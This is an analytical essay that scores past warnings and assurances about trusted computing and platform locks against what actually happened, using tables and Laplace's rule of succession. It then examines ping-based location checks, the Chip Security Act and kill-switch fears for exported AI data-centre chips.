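The step is the lock-in step that a warning predicts or an assurance rules out. Step 3 is refusal by services, step 4 is owners losing the off switch or the choice of whom to trust, and step 5 is a new purpose. A dash means the claim concerns none of the steps. The table leaves out the forecasts about free television and European cartridge law, which were neither warnings nor assurances.

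| Type | Author | Year | Claim | Step | Grade when due | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Anderson | 2003 | Switching trusted computing off costs too much | 3 | Did not come true (2008) | Partly true |
| Warning | Anderson | 2003 | Law firms need clients' permission to leave Office | 5 | Did not come true (2008) | Did not come true |
| Warning | Anderson | 2003 | One state can switch off another's PCs | 5 | Did not come true (2010) | Did not come true |
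| Warning | Anderson | 2003 | Online shopping is awkward without a trusted PC | 3 | Did not come true (2013) | Did not come true |
| Warning | Anderson | 2003 | The chip moves into the main processor | – | Did not come true ("a few years") | Came true |
| Warning | Anderson | 2003 | Free-software licences stop working as intended | 4 | – | Another route |
| Warning | Anderson | 2003 | Rented software stops when payments do | 5 | – | Another route |
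| Warning | Anderson | 2003 | Machines delete or report a plainly illegal file | 5 | – | Another route |
| Warning | Anderson | 2003 | PCs delete documents on civil or political orders | 5 | – | Did not come true |
| Warning | Anderson | 2003 | Films go only to approved players | 3 | – | Another route |
| Warning | Anderson | 2003 | Shops sell music that plays three times | 5 | – | Did not come true |
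| Warning | Anderson | 2003 | Songs vanish when payments stop | 5 | – | Another route |
| Warning | Anderson | 2003 | Region locks depend on where the PC was bought | 5 | – | Another route |
| Warning | Anderson | 2003 | Courts have e-books removed after sale | 5 | – | Partly true |
| Warning | Anderson | 2003 | E-book locks shut out blind readers | 4 | Partly true (2003) | Partly true |
| Warning | Stallman | 1997 | Lending a book becomes a crime | 5 | – | Not yet due |
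| Warning | Stallman | 1997 | Books report who reads them | 5 | – | Not yet due |
| Warning | Stallman | 1997 | Debuggers and free operating systems are illegal | 4 | – | Not yet due |
| Warning | Stallman | 1997 | Free scholarly reading disappears | – | – | Not yet due |
| Warning | Garrett | 2011 | Some PCs ship without an off switch | 4 | – | Came true |
| Warning | Garrett | 2011 | Linux is harder or impossible to install | 4 | – | Partly true |
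| Warning | Williamson | 2012 | Windows 8 ARM devices run nothing else | 4 | – | Came true |
| Warning | Williamson | 2012 | ARM laptops run only Windows | 4 | – | Did not come true |
| Warning | Newell | 2012 | Microsoft closes Windows to competitors | 4 | – | Did not come true |
| Warning | Newell | 2012 | Some top-tier PC makers leave the market | – | – | Partly true |
| Warning | EFF | 2013 | Locks spread to web text, images and code | 5 | – | Did not come true |
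| Warning | EFF | 2013 | New browsers need DRM companies' permission | 3 | – | Partly true |
| Warning | OSnews | 2015 | Microsoft bans the off switch | 4 | – | Did not come true |
| Warning | TechRadar | 2015 | A second system beside Windows 10 is incredibly hard | 4 | – | Did not come true |
| Warning | Sweeney | 2016 | Windows updates make Steam steadily worse | 5 | Did not come true (2021) | Did not come true |
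| Warning | Schoen | 2003 | Owners face enormous pressure to attest | 3 | – | Partly true |
| Warning | EFF | 2023 | Some websites block unapproved systems | 3 | – | Another route |
| Warning | EFF | 2023 | Web Environment Integrity hinders new browsers | 3 | – | Did not come true |
| Warning | F-Droid | 2025 | Developer verification ends the project as users know it | 4 | – | Not yet due |
| Warning | GrapheneOS | 2026 | Attestation increasingly locks out rivals | 3 | – | Not yet due |
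| Warning | Keep Android Open | 2026 | Phones block unregistered apps with no opt-out | 4 | – | Not yet due |
| Assurance | Safford | 2002 | The owner can switch the chip off | 4 | – | Partly true |
| Assurance | Safford | 2002 | The chip does not block programs or check serial numbers | 4 | – | Came true so far |
| Assurance | Safford | 2002 | The chip is not a tool for DRM | 5 | – | Came true so far |
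| Assurance | Safford | 2002 | The owner decides whether the chip identifies the machine | 4 | – | Partly true |
| Assurance | Safford | 2002 | Linux gets open code for the chip | – | – | Came true |
| Assurance | Apple | 2010 | The Mac App Store is not the only source of apps | 4 | – | Came true so far |
| Assurance | Mangefeste | 2011 | The customer is in control of the PC | 4 | – | Partly true |
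| Assurance | Mangefeste | 2011 | PC makers choose how owners control Secure Boot | 4 | – | Did not come true |
| Assurance | Singer and Mark | 2013 | Video locks do not lead to locks on images and text | 5 | – | Came true so far |
| Assurance | Microsoft | 2016 | Any store can carry UWP apps | 4 | – | Came true so far |
| Assurance | W3C | 2017 | Open-source browsers can use EME | 3 | – | Partly true |
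| Assurance | Apple | 2020 | Owners can opt out of online certificate checks | 4 | Did not come true (2021) | Did not come true |
| Assurance | Google | 2023 | Chrome drops Web Environment Integrity | 3 | – | Came true so far |
| Assurance | Google | 2023 | The replacement works only inside apps | 3 | – | Came true so far |
| Assurance | Scytales | 2025 | The EU age app does not depend on Google or Apple | 3 | – | Partly true |
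| Assurance | Swiss Confederation | 2025 | The Swiss wallet does without Play Integrity | 3 | – | Came true so far |
| Assurance | Google | 2025 | Side-loading is not going away | 4 | – | Came true so far |

Some entries needed a judgement. The warning about free-software licences counts as step 4 because owners could not make the system trust their own versions of the software, but someone else might call it step 3. Mangefeste's assurance about PC makers counts as a failure, although it would be true today. The forecast about blind readers was already partly true by the time it came due. In October 2003 the US Librarian of Congress allowed people to break the locks on e-books when every edition of the title blocked reading aloud.

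### Which steps came, and how late

| Type | Step | Came true | Partly true | Another route | Did not come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings due | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| | None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | All 29 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Assurances | 3 | 3 | 2 | – | 0 |
| | 4 | 4 | 3 | – | 2 |
| | 5 | 2 | 0 | – | 0 |
| | None | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| | All 17 | 10 | 5 | – | 2 |

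Every graded warning goes past step 2. Critics correctly assumed that the features would spread and turn on automatically, but the TPM took 19 years to get from IBM's ThinkPads to the Windows 11 requirements.

Warnings about refusal (step 3) mostly came true in some form, but late. Anderson's forecast that owners would lose too much by switching the feature off came partly true 13 years after its deadline. There was little evidence of the pressure on owners that Schoen predicted until phone apps began checking devices in the late 2010s. EFF warned that new browsers would be refused, and the first documented case came six years later. The delays occurred because a bank or a game company can turn people away only when nearly all its customers already have the feature (step 2), and the forecasters allowed too little time for that.

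At step 4, the two clearly correct predictions both concerned Windows RT tablets and came true within about a year. Garrett had heard from hardware companies and Williamson was reading Microsoft's published terms, so neither had to look far ahead. The four wrong predictions at this step all assumed that a stricter rule would follow the current one.

Warnings about step 5, a new purpose, proved right least often. Only one of eleven came even partly true through the feature it blamed, which is surprising if function creep is as normal as the AI Now Institute holds. New uses did appear, but the specific uses were hard to predict. Critics expected censors, studios and software monopolists to take over the hardware. Instead, the companies that did so were game makers trying to catch cheats and Apple, which punished a developer in the dispute over Fortnite on the Mac.

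Seven warnings had deadlines that have passed. Six had failed by their deadlines, but two of those six have since come true or partly true. Of Anderson's six dated claims, one was at least partly right in 2013, and three are in 2026.

Nine of the assurances promised owners control over their machines, and only four of those nine have held in full. The only two assurances that failed outright are in this group. Assurances that ruled out a specific use, such as DRM on the TPM or locks on web images, have held.

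### The right result from the wrong cause

In seven cases the predicted result came about without the feature the critic had blamed. Anderson predicted six of them. Four of his, namely rented software, songs that vanish, region checks and file screening, came about through company servers. The other two, films that play only on approved players and devices that won't run modified free software, came about through hardware other than the TPM.

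The seventh prediction, from EFF, was that websites would block unapproved systems. Doctorow (2026), writing for EFF in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, treats the newer reCAPTCHA check as the withdrawn proposal in another form and calls it experimental. Google's help page lists 25.41.30 as the minimum version of Play services on Android, up from 25.39.30 on an archived October 2025 page that PiunikaWeb found. Since Google has raised the minimum, the check doesn't look like an experiment about to end.

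Anderson was right that software companies wanted to charge rent and that studios wanted to control which player people used. He was wrong about how much they needed the chip. Even if his readers had refused every TPM, that would not have kept any song free of restrictions. A warning can be good evidence of what a company wants but poor evidence of which feature to oppose. The critics were right in 17 of 29 cases if the seven count as successes, but those seven don't count if the question is whether stopping the named feature would have helped.

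### What separated the cases

In each of four pairs, the two cases had much in common. The same copyright law covered songs and films. Microsoft set the Secure Boot rules for Intel-type PCs and ARM tablets in the same document. Google designed Play Integrity and Web Environment Integrity in almost the same way. Microsoft and Google both tried to steer software towards approved channels.

| Case | What became of the restriction | One gatekeeper | Outsiders gain by refusing | Most users lose nothing | Rivals offer an exit | Protest before rollout |
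|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song downloads | Sellers dropped it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Streamed films | It stayed | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intel-type PCs | Most owners kept an off switch | Yes | Not until 2021 | No | Few | Yes |
| Windows RT tablets | It stayed until the product died | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Web Environment Integrity | Google withdrew it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
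| Play Integrity | It stayed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few | No |
| Store-only Windows apps | Microsoft gave up | Yes | No | No | Few | Yes |
| Android developer verification | It is going ahead, with an opt-out | Yes | No | Yes | Few | Yes |

How much ordinary users stood to lose best distinguishes the warnings that came true from those that did not. Compulsory Secure Boot would have stopped Windows 7 customers from running their system, and a store-only Windows would have taken programs away from nearly everyone with a PC. Microsoft backed away from both. Compulsory Secure Boot on ARM tablets and Android's app registration rule took nothing from most people, because nobody had an older system to install on an ARM tablet and nearly all Android installations already involve registered apps.

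When most users lose nothing from a restriction, whether it lasts depends on whether people can go elsewhere. Streamed films, Play Integrity and developer verification all leave people with few alternatives, and all three restrictions are in force or on their way. People had alternatives in music, where record companies could point to the CD, and on the web, where a site that demanded Google's tokens would have lost visitors who used other browsers. Windows RT buyers also had alternatives, but Microsoft kept the lock even as they bought other products.

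Alternatives can also shrink. GrapheneOS needs phone makers willing to support it, and TechSpot's *GrapheneOS accuses Google of pressuring phone makers to stay away* (2026) reports the project's allegation, made in a post on X, that Google has been warning them against it. This is only one side's account. Sneddon's *Firefox for Android adding Google Integrity checks* (June 2026) reports that Mozilla is adding Play Integrity support to its Android browser. In 2023, rival browsers were the main reason a web version of Play Integrity could fail.

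Having a single gatekeeper matters less than critics suppose. Six of the eight cases had one, but they had opposite results, and film locks have lasted with three gatekeepers. Gains to outsiders predict only which features reach step 3. Secure Boot had been on PCs for nine years before game companies found a reason to demand it.

Courts and regulators changed none of the eight cases. In other cases, judges struck down the broadcast flag, and EU law forced Apple to allow other app stores. Both changes required a body with clear authority over a clearly defined rule, and Apple's took 16 years. Six of the eight cases drew protest before rollout, so protest does little to distinguish their outcomes, though it seems to have won concessions in some.

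With eight cases and this many conditions, someone who already knows the results can always find a pattern, so the pattern needs to be tested on a case whose outcome isn't known yet, such as Android. If the account above is right, Google will extend developer verification to F-Droid's apps in 2027 without a reversal, because few users will notice and few can leave.

### One estimate and its range

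A simple way to turn a count into a forecast is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century. It adds one to the successes and two to the cases:

estimate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Ten of the 29 warnings came true or partly true through the feature they named, so the estimated success rate under Laplace's rule of succession is 11/31, or 35%. The rule assumes at the start that every success rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely, so its estimate with no cases is one half. Each case then moves the estimate towards the observed rate. The same assumption also gives a range that contains the true rate with 95% probability.

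| What counts as a success | Count | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning came true | 3 of 29 | 13% | 4–27% |
| Warning came true or partly true | 10 of 29 | 35% | 20–53% |
| The same, or by another route | 17 of 29 | 58% | 41–75% |
| Assurance has held in full | 10 of 17 | 58% | 36–78% |

The next such warning will therefore probably be mostly wrong about the mechanism, and there is little basis for saying whether its chance of proving right is one in five or one in two. That uncertainty comes more from how success is defined than from the small sample.

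Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the warnings as independent. Anderson made 15 of the 29, most of them based on one product that never shipped, and most of the PC forecasts concern Microsoft. If the 29 warnings provide only as much information as ten independent cases, the range around the middle estimate widens from 20–53% to about 13–64%.

### Whose forecasts survive

Relying on remembered forecasts can make the critics look less accurate as well as more accurate, because extreme warnings are memorable too. A warning that a president could switch off China's PCs with a button is easier to remember than a dull claim about certificates. People also remember forecasts as firmer than they were, as they did with Newell's.

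The record is biased more strongly in favour of the assurances. Apple removed its promise about certificate checks from its support page, and the failure is on record only because developers had noticed the promise. Nobody knows how many other promises disappeared unnoticed. Several of the assurances that have held are also recent and have had little time to fail. If the five made since 2023 are excluded, the share that held in full falls from 59% to 50%, or six of twelve.

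A fair sample would have to be chosen without knowing which forecasts came true, for example by taking every forecast in the comments to one public consultation, or every one a campaign group published in a given year. The anonymous reader's correct prediction in 2011 that games would require Secure Boot suggests that such a sample would include some accurate forecasts that nobody now quotes, along with a great many wrong ones.

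### Warnings that people heeded

A warning may prove wrong because people acted on it. Philosophers and economists have studied such forecasts since at least the 1950s, often using the example of an economist who predicts a glut of wheat. Farmers believe the forecast and plant something else, so the glut never comes.

*Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the worry that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought it ruled out economic forecasting altogether. Three later economists answered that a forecaster can allow for the reaction if the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast. For example, suppose a company would impose a restriction with probability 0.8 if nobody predicted it, and a published forecast F lowers this to 0.8 − 0.6F. A forecast of 0.5 is then exactly right, since 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

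But companies often react abruptly rather than gradually, and then such a number may not exist. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose distancing only if the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. Any forecast above one half leads to few infections, and any forecast of one half or less leads to many, so every forecast is wrong. It would be correct, however, to forecast many infections without distancing and few with it. Critics of security features could likewise predict that websites will shut out unapproved browsers if nobody objects, but nobody could grade that forecast if people did object.

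Whether a failed warning should count against the critic depends on how much the warning itself affected the outcome. Kopec's *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (2011) illustrates this with an invented election with three voters. If an analyst keeps her prediction private, a win for the predicted candidate favours her hypothesis by 3 to 1. If she publishes it, the same win may favour the hypothesis by 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, or count slightly against it, depending on which voters react.

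The same arithmetic applies to platform locks. Suppose a critic's theory gives an 80% chance that a company will close its platform, and a rival theory gives 30%. If nobody protests and the platform stays open, this favours the rival theory by 70 to 20, or 3.5 to 1. If protest stops half of all closures, the chances of closure fall to 40% and 15%, and an open platform favours the rival theory by only 85 to 60, or about 1.4 to 1.

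All this assumes that protest did stop some closures. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, objects that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and proposes comparing predictions from one theory over time. If the theory predicted well before people could react and badly once they believed it, and their reaction is enough to explain the failure, the theory defeated itself. For a product decision, four kinds of evidence would help:

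- The company had committed itself before the protest, with code, money or a launch date.
- Its internal records from the time give the protest as the reason.
- No other reason, such as cost or poor sales, would have been enough.
- A similar feature from the same company drew little protest and went ahead.

Web Environment Integrity comes closest to a case in which protest stopped a feature. Google promised to remove the code it had in Chromium, while the similar Play Integrity met no comparable protest and survived. Google said that it had heard the feedback, although a company has reason to say so whatever its motives. Rick, a member of the Chrome team, wrote in the same thread that they had designed their process to be "safe to fail", so withdrawal may also have been easy. The protest did not settle the matter, because Google's reCAPTCHA requirement was in place within two years.

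Apple's plan to check photos on the iPhone is nearly as good a case. Apple dropped the plan after announcing it, and in 2023 an Apple executive defended that decision to a child-safety group with the critics' argument that scanning for one kind of content could lead to scanning for others. Android's advanced flow, which Forsythe attributes to feedback from experienced users, is a smaller concession of the same kind.

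The evidence is weaker for the older cases. Anderson wrote only that public reaction "seems to have caused" Intel to pause over the Pentium serial number. Commercial motives could explain both Microsoft's retreat from Palladium and its freer terms for ARM laptops, even without pressure from campaigners.

Protest probably helped prevent one of the twelve warnings that did not come true, about Web Environment Integrity and new browsers. It may also have helped prevent four of Anderson's warnings that depended on Palladium or something like it. Excluding all five raises the share of warnings that came at least partly true from 34% to 42%. The most generous reading of the critics' record assumes that all five would have come true if nobody had objected, and counting them that way raises the share to 52%.

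## Location checks on AI chips and the fear of a kill switch

The pattern from PCs and phones can also be tested on the chips that train and run AI systems in data centres, which few people will ever own. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of the most powerful ones to China, mainly to keep them from the Chinese military, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions ever since. In the simplest scheme, a buyer in a permitted country promises in writing where the servers will stay, then ships them to China.

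Nvidia no longer disputes the smuggling. Its chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In March, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the charges gave new urgency to a bill that would require chip exporters to do more to prevent diversion.

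That bill is the Chip Security Act. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, now relies largely on paperwork and site visits to learn where chips have gone. The bill's backers want better evidence, possibly from the chip itself. Critics fear that location checks will turn into control over what a chip does and end in a kill switch, which would let someone other than the owner disable the chip remotely.

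### What a ping can prove

The method with the most support is ping-based location verification, which is remote attestation with a stopwatch:

1. Whoever runs the check sets up a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known place.
2. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the result.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

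The signature shows which chip answered, and the time limits how far away it can be. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to make the journey twice, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to that limit. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. Someone cheating can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer.

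How useful this is depends on how far the landmark is from China. Hainan, the closest Chinese province to Singapore, is about 2,000 km away, so a reply from there to a landmark in Singapore would need at least 20 ms over fibre. A chip that answers in 10 ms could be in Malaysia or Indonesia but not in China. Even over a perfect radio link, which carries signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, the chip could be at most 1,500 km away. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the reply came back within about 1.4 ms, which leaves hardly any time for the chip to sign.

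The timing check is based on sound physics, but the rest of the scheme has gaps. Someone who extracts a chip's private key can put it in a cheap device next to the landmark, and that device can then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. The attacker may own the chip and have a laboratory and plenty of time, so the designers face the same problem as the makers of DRM, who must also protect keys inside hardware the attacker owns.

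A smuggler can also keep the chip off the internet. The landmark then gets no reply, which could mean smuggling, a power cut or a strict firewall, so somebody has to go and check. This makes a kill switch tempting, because a chip that needed a fresh approval every month would stop working if the smuggler kept it offline.

A ping also doesn't reveal who is using the chip. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained in his opening statement of reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could all be in the locations listed on their export papers.

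The fullest public assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It compares the methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are, and prefers pings from a central system, backed by physical inspections, to video inspections, mailing chips in for checking and inventory software. CSET expects pings to cost less than inspections as the number of chips grows. But it claims only modest benefits, which are leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers, and warns that the shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention.

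Two of CSET's recommendations affect the risk of lock-in. It recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks, because a chip designer checking its own customers has a conflict of interest. It also suggests letting companies choose their method at first, after which BIS could make the best one compulsory. That may be sensible engineering, but it also amounts to recommending step 1 followed by step 4.

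### How the bill changed

Members of both parties introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* in May 2025, and it has become milder since. The first text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. A marked-up draft dated 15 July, *Chip Security Act* (2025), doubled that time and listed several ways to comply. The sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, carried most of those changes into *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), drafted in August for that year's defence bill.

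The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version on 26 March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main passages. In June Huizenga offered a further revision for the next defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | May 2025 | August 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, after a report at 210 days and a proposed rule at 270 |
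| Ways to comply | Location verification | Audits, certified inventories, pings or another method Commerce accepts | Much the same list | Much the same list |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory within 180 days | Compulsory within one year | Compulsory under a rule due within one year | Commerce may make them compulsory |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years | Within two years, then yearly for three |
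| If the study favours new mechanisms | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The largest change is in what Commerce would have to study. The May 2025 text required it to examine "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what a chip is computing, and ways to alter the functions of illegally acquired chips. The second is close to a kill switch, so critics had grounds for their fear. The July draft removed both. The early texts also let Commerce look for mechanisms that served any national security or foreign policy aim it thought appropriate. The August amendment kept that provision, but the June 2026 amendment omits it and lists aims that range from detecting diversion to protecting American technology leadership.

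The July draft also introduced a clause on kill switches, which the August 2025 and June 2026 amendments keep. Under this clause, the measure does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a chip stop working outside an approved area. Under a companion clause, the measure also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

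This is only limited reassurance, because "direct" means that Congress would not be ordering a kill switch but would not be forbidding one either. Commerce already has broad powers under older export law. The June text still has Commerce examine any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and then lets it require improved mechanisms. Commerce could also keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip and add any country to the list of forbidden destinations.

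The June text also has limits. It covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, and only those outside the United States. Commerce could vary the method by region and company, and could waive the rules if they burdened American firms too heavily while foreign chips were not covered.

Some people think the bill has become too weak. Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a company could move incriminating machines before the inspectors arrived. She estimates that improved mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the law passes. She assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, which is plausible but undocumented.

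### The defence bill of December 2026

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved Huizenga's bill 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Lawmakers then tried to attach it and two other chip measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

Scott endorsed the three measures on the day of the Nvidia hearing. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Politico considered this significant because he had not backed them before. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. As of 4 December the negotiators had not published the final text, and the kill-switch clause could still change.

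Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who expects President Trump to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the money in it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%. That looks low if Faisal is right about Scott, though Nvidia got a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the previous year's defence bill.

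### The warnings and who gains from them

The public dispute over kill switches began on 31 July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed to stay within American export limits. The regulator mentioned the calls in Congress for tracking and claimed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. Nobody has published evidence that the H20 contains such a function.

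Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on the company's blog five days later. He wrote that its chips "do not and should not" have kill switches or backdoors, and that building them in would be a gift to hackers. As a precedent, he cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption device with a backdoor for the American government. Researchers soon found flaws in it. He also rejected a comparison with the feature that finds a lost phone, because that is optional software the user controls.

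Nvidia had just regained permission to sell the H20 in China, so Reber needed to reassure Chinese buyers as well as discourage Congress. His technical argument is still strong, because a function that can disable thousands of data centres is a target for every hostile intelligence service, and anyone who stole its key could disable them all at once. The argument applies much less to a ping, which reads a clock and a signature and cannot shut anything down.

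The draft that changed the kill-switch language came two weeks before the Chinese summons, so neither man's intervention explains the change. Companies may well have lobbied before then, but the public dispute came after the concession.

Later objections were about practicality. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Its members, including Nvidia, earn much of their income abroad and would bear the cost and the blame if the checks failed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington non-profit, also criticized the bill.

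Nvidia, a member of the group, apparently had fewer doubts in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill. Foster recalled Nvidia's staff saying "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not answer the magazine's questions. Foster wants the bill to pass, which may affect his account, but Nvidia announced later that month that its own software was doing something very similar.

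The Chinese government has good reason to worry about a remote off switch because Chinese companies run on American chips, and more so since Microsoft cut off Nayara in 2025. It also wants those companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic makers, and suspicion of Nvidia helps with that. Officials discouraged purchases of the H20 within weeks of the summons. The damage to trust in American technology that Reber feared from kill switches therefore happened in China without one. By July 2026 Beijing had broadened its complaint. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes its protest against adding the three measures to the defence bill.

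The sponsors say the location checks concern only smuggling. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the chairman, Brian Mast, says the United States needs confidence that exported chips do not reach the Chinese military. In its *Action Alert* (2026), FDD Action, a lobbying group that favours a hard line on China, urged a vote for technical measures to "detect and prevent" smuggling. Location pings can only detect it, so if smuggling continues after the checks are in place, people who wanted prevention will have a reason to ask for something stronger, and they can cite the checks' reports.

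Supporters also offer an incentive. The preamble of the first bill suggested that verifiable chips could allow looser export rules and larger shipments to friendly countries. That would benefit Nvidia, and it gives honest buyers in places such as Malaysia a reason to accept a check that gives the Americans little new information.

### Nvidia's own tool

While the bill was moving through Congress, Nvidia built much of what the bill called for. In December 2025 the company announced software that data-centre operators could install to monitor their chips' power use, temperature, errors and location. Nvidia said the software was opt-in and could read data from a chip but not change how the chip works. It became generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence.

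On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang faced questions in the House, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets them prove the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia put its coverage at over 100,000 data-centre chips, a small share of the millions the company sells each year.

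Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200 chips to China and has told investors to expect no revenue there, although sales of weaker chips still brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter. With little business left to lose in China and Congress threatening subpoenas, the company had less reason to resist location checks and more reason to run them itself.

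Fleet Intelligence's success so far doesn't show whether BIS could track chips when their operators don't cooperate. Most operators of those 100,000 chips installed the software because they wanted it, whereas a neocloud that is secretly reselling its servers has a strong incentive to make the software report false data. The tool also lacks the independence CSET recommended, because Nvidia supplies the software as well as customers' current and future chips.

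| Date | Development | Lock-in step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nvidia announces the software as opt-in | 1 |
| May 2026 | Any customer can have it | 1 |
| November 2026 | Nvidia requires it of non-US neoclouds | 4, for those customers |
| December 2026 | Congress is close to requiring some form of check on exported chips | 4, for nearly all foreign buyers, if it becomes law |
| Not proposed in the current texts | Workload checks or remote disabling | 5 |

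The sequence skipped two steps. Fleet Intelligence was never on by default, and no outside service has refused companies that lack it. Instead, Nvidia made it a condition of sale. Nvidia has not explained what happens to a neocloud that declines, but new chips are scarce enough that the threat of not getting any would be sufficient. Its leverage is therefore commercial. An operator can presumably still delete the software, just as a PC owner can still switch off the TPM, but will be worse off for it.

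Nvidia advertised the tool mainly for keeping chips healthy, but it is now used in American export audits. That could suggest step 5 has already begun, although press reports in December 2025 described its use against smuggling from the start. In the following year, some customers could no longer choose whether to use it.

That took less than 12 months, compared with 19 years for the TPM. Nvidia could add its check through software to chips already in service, and it was responding to a request from one government rather than waiting for decisions by a million app developers.

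### How a data-centre chip differs from a phone

Much of the objection to phone attestation is that it shuts individuals out of services they need. The buyers of AI chips are companies with lawyers, contracts and export files that already give the building's address. Location checks are also far less troubling for privacy on chips than they would be on phones, because a phone's location reveals where its owner sleeps and whom she visits, while a server rack should stay in the same room for years.

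Like DRM, location checks are designed from the start with the owner as a suspect, so they can't gradually become a tool against owners. The change to watch for is their use expanding from smuggling to other conflicts, such as sanctions, trade disputes or disagreements over what a customer's AI may do.

Remotely disabling a data centre would also do more harm than disabling a phone, because it could stop the hospitals, banks and ministries that rent from it. Anderson's forecast that one state could turn off another's PCs failed because PCs don't depend on a single foreign supplier for permission to run. AI chips come closer to that kind of dependence. Nvidia's recent chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a kill switch might need no new hardware, only an update that operators had to install. This is another case of Volokh's cost mechanism, since an existing security feature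 could make a later control easier to add.

Big customers can push back in ways phone owners can't. A foreign government planning a national data centre can ask for contractual guarantees, run the machines without an internet connection or buy fewer of them. But a phone owner who dislikes Google can buy an iPhone, while a buyer who wants the fastest AI chips has few options that American export law doesn't cover. AMD's chips would fall under the same rules as Nvidia's.

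### The next two steps

The conditions that separated the earlier cases give different answers for a location check and a kill switch.

| Condition | Location check | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper | Nearly: Nvidia, with the US government behind it | The same |
| Outsiders gain by refusing | Yes: it helps enforce export law | Yes |
| Most users lose nothing | Yes: honest operators report an address they have already given | No: every foreign operator would depend on Washington's goodwill |
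| Rivals offer an exit | Few, except in China | Few, but buyers would have more reason to look for one |
| Protest before rollout | Yes | Yes |

The location check looks most like Play Integrity and Android's developer verification, both of which are going ahead. The kill switch looks more like compulsory Secure Boot on Intel-type PCs, a requirement Microsoft backed away from.

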